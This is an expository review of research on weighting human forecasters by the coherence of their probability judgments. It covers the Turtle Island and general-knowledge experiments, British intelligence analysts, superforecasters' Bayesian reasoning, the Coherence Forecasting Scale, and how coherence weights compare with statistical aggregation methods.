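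Weighting forecasters by coherence improved accuracy in the 2019 experiment, but the size of the improvement varied with the elicitation method and the weighting method. Some variation is to be expected from the formulas. If one way of asking produces small and similar incoherence scores, exponential weights will be almost equal and will hardly change the forecast, while rank weights will still give first place twice the weight of second. Whether the steeper rank weights do better then depends on whether those small differences reflect knowledge or noise. It is therefore risky to apply a formula that worked for direct judgments to ratio judgments without testing it again.

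Judges are overconfident when their probabilities are too extreme, for example when the events they call 90% likely happen only 70% of the time. Fan and colleagues found similar overconfidence under direct and ratio judgment, which isn't surprising, since a coherent judge can still be far too sure.

Coherentization doesn't necessarily make a judge less confident. If a judge gives 0.9 to an event and 0.3 to its negation, coherentization lowers both by 0.1, and the gap between them remains 0.6. Ratio judgments can also leave overconfidence uncorrected. A judge who says that an event is nine times as likely as its negation, when four times would be right, ends up at 90% instead of 80%, and no other answer contradicts the exaggeration.

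### The gap between calibration and test items

For practical use, the most important result is that weighting helped more on the calibration items than on the test items. An aggregator can either ask each judge for several linked probabilities about the event in question and compute new weights every time (same-question coherence), or test the judges once and apply those weights to later questions (other-question coherence).

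Testing judges once takes far fewer answers than computing a separate weight for every question. If each same-question weight requires three linked probabilities, 500 forecasting questions require 1,500 answers from every judge. A one-off test with 20 such sets takes 60 answers, after which each judge gives one probability per question, for a total of 560. But the test items imitate the one-off test, and the benefit was weaker on them, so the gains on the calibration items are too high an estimate of what screening would achieve.

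The gap looks like overfitting, the familiar problem of weights that work best on the data used to build them, but the usual explanation doesn't apply. Weights based on past accuracy can reward luck, because whoever computes them has seen the outcomes. Coherence weights use no outcomes at all, so a lucky guess on a calibration item can't raise anybody's weight. (Overfitting could still enter if an aggregator tried many formulas and kept the one with the best results.)

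A more likely explanation is that coherence depends partly on the question as well as the person. Someone who knows one subject well enough to answer consistently may be guessing on the next. Weights from the same question reflect that specific knowledge, while weights from unrelated questions can reflect only what carries over, such as numeracy or care. The arithmetic link between incoherence and error would also favor same-question weights wherever an aggregator applies weights to unrepaired probabilities, because a judge's contradictions on the calibration items are part of the error on those items but not on others. Differences between the two sets of questions could matter too, since weighting can help less when judges all know about the same amount.

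These explanations have different implications for how someone running a forecasting group should choose screening questions. If coherence mainly reflects knowledge of the subject, the questions should come from the same field as the forecasts, and a general knowledge test would be a poor way to choose people to forecast oil prices. If coherence mainly reflects numeracy and care, almost any set of linked questions would work.

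## When coherence predicts accuracy and when it misleads

According to Collins and colleagues, whether coherence reflects knowledge of the subject or skill with probabilities depends on the task. In some tasks the rules of probability produce the right answer, so following them makes a judge both coherent and accurate (what they call the causal route). In other tasks the rules can't supply the answer, but people who know it are coherent anyway, so an aggregator can use coherence to find them (the diagnostic route).

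Their example of the causal route is Turtle Island, a fictional island with two species of turtle that look identical and differ only in how often they carry certain forms of two genes. Charley Wu, a co-author, had earlier used it in four experiments with 2,858 people. Half of them learned how common each species was and how often it carried each form of a gene, then had to work out how common each form was overall and how likely a turtle carrying it was to belong to a given species. The other half worked in the opposite direction.

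Suppose, using made-up figures, that 20% of the turtles are Bayosians, and that 70% of Bayosians but only 30% of the other species carry a certain gene form. Then 14% of all turtles are Bayosians with that form and 24% are other turtles with it, so 38% carry it in total. A turtle that carries it therefore has a 14/38, or about 37%, chance of being a Bayosian. Nobody could know this beforehand, but judges who apply Bayes' theorem to the figures they were given get the right answer, and the same theorem is the test of their coherence.

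The moon-landing question is an example of the diagnostic route. People can't use probability theory to work out who first set foot on the moon, but anyone who remembers that it was Armstrong will be coherent without trying. Collins and colleagues expect forecasting to involve both routes, since a good forecaster needs to know what is driving events and how to combine that knowledge into a probability.

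### How much the weights helped

The moon question comes from the experiments in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, in which 58 psychology undergraduates judged statements on 60 general-knowledge topics. Each topic had four statements: one answer, its negation, a rival answer, and a statement that one or the other answer was true. Adjusting the judgments to make them coherent and then weighting them improved on the simple average by up to 30%.

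Collins and colleagues reanalyzed these data together with Wu's. They randomly drew groups of up to 100 people from each experiment, repeated this 1,000 times, and tried all three weighting formulas at three strengths ($\beta$ = 1, 10 and 100). Weighting by same-question coherence gave a mean absolute error up to 21.4% lower than the simple average's on general knowledge and up to 38.0% lower on Turtle Island.

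Each figure is the best result from 3,600 combinations of formula, strength, group size, source of the weights and experimental condition, so an aggregator choosing a combination in advance would probably do worse. The simulated groups also reuse the same people. A group of 100 drawn from 30 students includes many of them several times, so a thousand such groups can show that the result is stable for those students and questions, but not that it would hold for others.

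The two percentages also have different baselines. Since averaging can't reduce mean absolute error on true-or-false questions, the whole 21.4% came from the weights. On Turtle Island the true values lay between 0 and 1, so the simple average had already removed some of the error, and weighting took a further 38.0% off what was left. (The 30% in the 2013 article isn't comparable with either, because it used squared error.)

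Weighting people by their coherence on other questions improved accuracy much less. For general-knowledge questions, Collins and colleagues weighted each student's answers on a topic by the student's average incoherence on the other 59 topics. This reduced error only slightly, and hardly at all in the experiment where students judged related statements one after another. The weighted forecast was still more accurate than the simple average in most of the simulated groups, so using it carried little risk.

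In the Turtle Island study, judges' coherence on one kind of probability (such as how common a gene form is) determined their weights for the other kind (how likely a turtle with that form is to be a Bayosian). These weights usually helped, though again far less than weights based on coherence on the same questions. That fits the idea of two routes, since someone who can apply Bayes' theorem to one turtle question can probably apply it to the next. But the two kinds of question are so similar that this result is only weak evidence that a probability quiz would identify good election forecasters.

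### Why it helped to keep related questions apart

The 2013 data come from two experiments that differed in the order of the questions. In one, 28 students judged all the statements on a topic consecutively. In the other, 30 students judged one statement from every topic before returning to any topic. Weighting worked better in this spaced version. Even in groups of two, it beat the simple average more than 82% of the time with each formula, compared with more than 59% when the statements on a topic were consecutive. It beat the simple average in every simulated group once groups had 11 judges in the spaced version and 27 in the other.

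Spacing related statements apart makes coherence a better sign of knowledge, because it makes it harder for people to be coherent through arithmetic alone. Suppose a student has no idea who was first on the moon and puts Armstrong at 40% and Aldrin at 30%. If "Armstrong or Aldrin" comes next, the student can add the two numbers and give a coherent answer of 70%. Sixty statements later, the student has probably forgotten both numbers and may well say 50%. A student who knows the answer doesn't have to remember any numbers, so spacing leaves that student as coherent as before.

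For tasks like Turtle Island, Collins and colleagues instead recommend making the questions as clear and easy as possible, because whatever makes judges more coherent on these tasks should also make them more accurate.

### Coherent for the wrong reasons

Some people answer 50% when they mean that they don't know, which produces a cluster of answers that the 2013 article calls the "fifty–fifty blip". Checking a statement against its negation can't detect these judges, because two answers of 50% add up to 100%. The students' forecasts therefore improved more when the coherence check left the negation out. Answering 50% to each of the other three statements gives an incoherence score of 0.29. With exponential weights, such a judge gets 75% of a coherent judge's weight at $\beta$ = 1 but only 6% at $\beta$ = 10.

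No such remedy is available for Turtle Island, because answering 50% throughout satisfies Bayes' theorem (0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 0.5). Collins and colleagues found four participants who had answered this way. Their mean absolute error was about 0.25, and they substantially reduced accuracy under the strongest weighting. In one of the two conditions, the weighted forecast was less accurate with 100 judges than with 25, though still better than the simple average. Larger groups are more likely to include one of these people. If one judge in 350 answers 50% to everything, the chance that a random group includes at least one is about 7% for 25 judges and 25% for 100.

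The other troublesome judge is the false expert, who is certain that Aldrin was first on the moon. Collins and colleagues suggest that spacing the questions also helps to keep overconfidence from passing as expertise. That seems unlikely to work on this judge, who is certain enough to give the same answers however far apart the questions are.

Strong weights make both problems worse. Suppose nine judges each assign a probability of 0.7 to a true statement and have an incoherence score of 0.1, while a tenth is perfectly coherent. The table shows the group forecast under exponential weights for different tenth judges.

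| Strength of weighting | Real expert (says 1) | Says 50% to everything | False expert (says 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average ($\beta$ = 0) | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| $\beta$ = 1 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| $\beta$ = 10 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| $\beta$ = 100 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

Who the tenth judge is barely affects the forecast at $\beta$ = 1, but at $\beta$ = 100 that judge alone determines it, and the aggregator can't tell from the incoherence scores which column applies. In the general-knowledge data, the coherent and certain judges were usually right, so stronger weighting lowered the average error, but it also slightly lowered the share of groups in which weighting beat the simple average. On Turtle Island, stronger weighting helped up to a point and then began to hurt. Collins and colleagues prefer the exponential formula, mainly because an aggregator can keep the weighting mild.

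They doubt that removing everyone who answers 50% throughout would be enough. Sometimes 50% is an honest answer. They would rather prevent the problem when asking the questions, for instance by letting judges skip any they know nothing about.

### The intelligence analysts

Weighting failed in Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami's test of 50 British intelligence analysts. The analysts read about a fictional region where four tribes made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the population. They learned what percentage of each tribe had each of 12 characteristics, such as being employed or wearing traditional clothing, and which of the 12 a detained person had. They then judged how likely the detainee was to belong to each tribe. If the characteristics are independent within each tribe, Bayes' theorem gives probabilities of 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%. Half of the analysts used Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a technique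 that intelligence agencies teach for comparing explanations, but it didn't make them more accurate.

Mandel and colleagues coherentized the answers, then formed random groups of up to 49 analysts and combined their probabilities with equal weights and again with exponential coherence weights ($\beta$ = 5). The coherence-weighted forecasts were slightly less accurate than the equally weighted ones. The simple average of all 50 analysts' coherentized judgments had a mean absolute error of 0.09, 61% below the 0.23 of their original answers.

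Weighting did not work here, even though this appears to be a causal task like Turtle Island. The most likely explanation is that the coherence check tested only whether the four probabilities summed to 1, which has little to do with Bayes' theorem. An analyst could pass it while ignoring all the evidence. Someone who gave every tribe 25% would have been perfectly coherent, with an error of 0.135, slightly lower than the analysts' average of 0.15 after repair. Repeating the tribes' population shares would have reduced the error to 0.095.

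The analysts' answers may also have contained little knowledge for the weights to draw on. When Mandel and colleagues shuffled each analyst's probabilities among the four tribes, the average error rose only from 0.13 to 0.16. Averaging did bring out some knowledge, since larger groups of analysts ranked the tribes more accurately and larger groups of random answers did not. But most of the drop in error came from noise cancelling out, which happened about as much with random numbers.

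### Coherence as a lasting skill

If coherence is partly a stable skill, an aggregator could test people once and use the result for years. The best-known evidence concerns superforecasters, the most accurate 2% of participants in a series of geopolitical forecasting tournaments funded by the US intelligence community. In *How generalizable is good judgment?*, Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017) gave five Bayesian reasoning problems to 67 superforecasters, 90 regular forecasters and 186 undergraduates. In one problem, 10 of 1,000 people have HIV. All 10 test positive, but so do 40 of the other 990, so a person who tests positive has a 20% chance of being infected. Among the superforecasters, 78% came within a percentage point of the answer, compared with 49% of the regular forecasters and 44% of the undergraduates. On the hardest problem, the figures were 34%, 13% and 5%.

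Superforecasters who got a problem wrong were generally about as far off as anyone else who did. More of them knew or used Bayes' theorem, but there is little sign that their intuitions were better. The comparison also can't show that reasoning skill made them accurate, because they had worked in elite teams, while the regular forecasters had worked alone without training in probability. The problems also test whether people can reach a known answer, which isn't quite the same as testing whether their own forecasts are consistent with one another.

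Ho and colleagues built a more direct test, the Coherence Forecasting Scale, which measures how well people apply several rules of probability. One rule, monotonicity, implies that an event can't be more likely to happen by June than by December of the same year. A separate test is useful because forecasting sites often force each person's probabilities to sum to 100%, which hides contradictions that an aggregator would want to count.

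In three forecasting tournaments that rewarded accuracy, one of them on a public website, people who scored higher on the scale made more accurate forecasts. The scale explained more of the differences in accuracy than any other psychological or demographic measure that Ho and colleagues collected.

In an earlier poster, Ho and Budescu reported a correlation of −0.41 between coherence scores and Brier scores among 243 forecasters on the website Good Judgment Open. Lower Brier scores are better, so more coherent forecasters tended to be more accurate. The correlation accounts for about 17% of the variation in accuracy between people. It was stronger than the correlations for numeracy and for cognitive reflection, the tendency to check an intuitive answer before giving it. When people took the coherence scale again a week later, the two sets of scores correlated at between 0.66 and 0.76, which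 is respectable, though a week is a short time over which to establish a lasting trait.

Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho (2021), in *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool*, list coherence among the predictors of a forecaster's accuracy, but say that past accuracy is consistently a better predictor than any of the others. A coherence test is therefore most useful for new forecasters without a track record.

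Even for newcomers, other tests compete with coherence as predictors of accuracy. In *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024) gave a battery of tests that included the Coherence Forecasting Scale to groups of 170 and 1,194 people. Overall performance on the battery correlated at about −0.7 with forecasting error in both groups. In the smaller group, a 17-minute selection of tests without the coherence scale still had a correlation of −0.61. It included number puzzles, a vocabulary test and a test of "denominator neglect", the mistake of preferring 9 chances in 100 to 1 in 10 because 9 is the bigger number. Merkle and colleagues chose these tests for how much they revealed per minute about general performance on the battery, not for how well each predicted forecasting accuracy, so the omission of the coherence scale doesn't show that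 coherence is a worse predictor.

Skill with probabilities seems to matter for forecasting accuracy beyond general intelligence. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* describes a one-hour assessment in which Bayesian reasoning and attention to base rates (how common something is in general) predicted accuracy even after controlling for standard measures of intelligence.

### From better forecasters to better group forecasts

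All these correlations concern individuals, and choosing more accurate individuals doesn't guarantee a more accurate group. Suppose the true probability of an event is 0.6. Two coherent judges both say 0.7, and two less coherent ones say 0.4 and 0.8. Each coherent judge is off by 0.1 and each of the others by 0.2. Yet the coherent pair's average is still off by 0.1, while the average of all four is 0.65, off by only 0.05, because the less coherent judges' errors cancel each other out.

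Ho's 2021 dissertation, *Developing and Validating a Method of Coherence-Based Judgment Aggregation*, tested group forecasts directly. One sample came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and the other from Good Judgment Open. Ho compared coherence-based weights with other "behavioral" methods, which use information about the forecasters, such as their numeracy, and with "statistical" methods, which use only the forecasts. The statistical methods included taking the median and averaging the logarithms of the odds, which combines forecasts of 0.9 and 0.5 into 0.75, while the simple average gives 0.70.

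In both samples, the best behavioral method was to keep only a subset of highly coherent forecasters. A statistical method was even more accurate and didn't require anyone to take a test. However, the accuracy of the statistical methods generally varied more, while that of the coherence-based methods stayed fairly steady as crowd size changed. Ho also tried several methods of each kind, and an aggregator who must choose one before the events happen can't be sure of choosing the most accurate.
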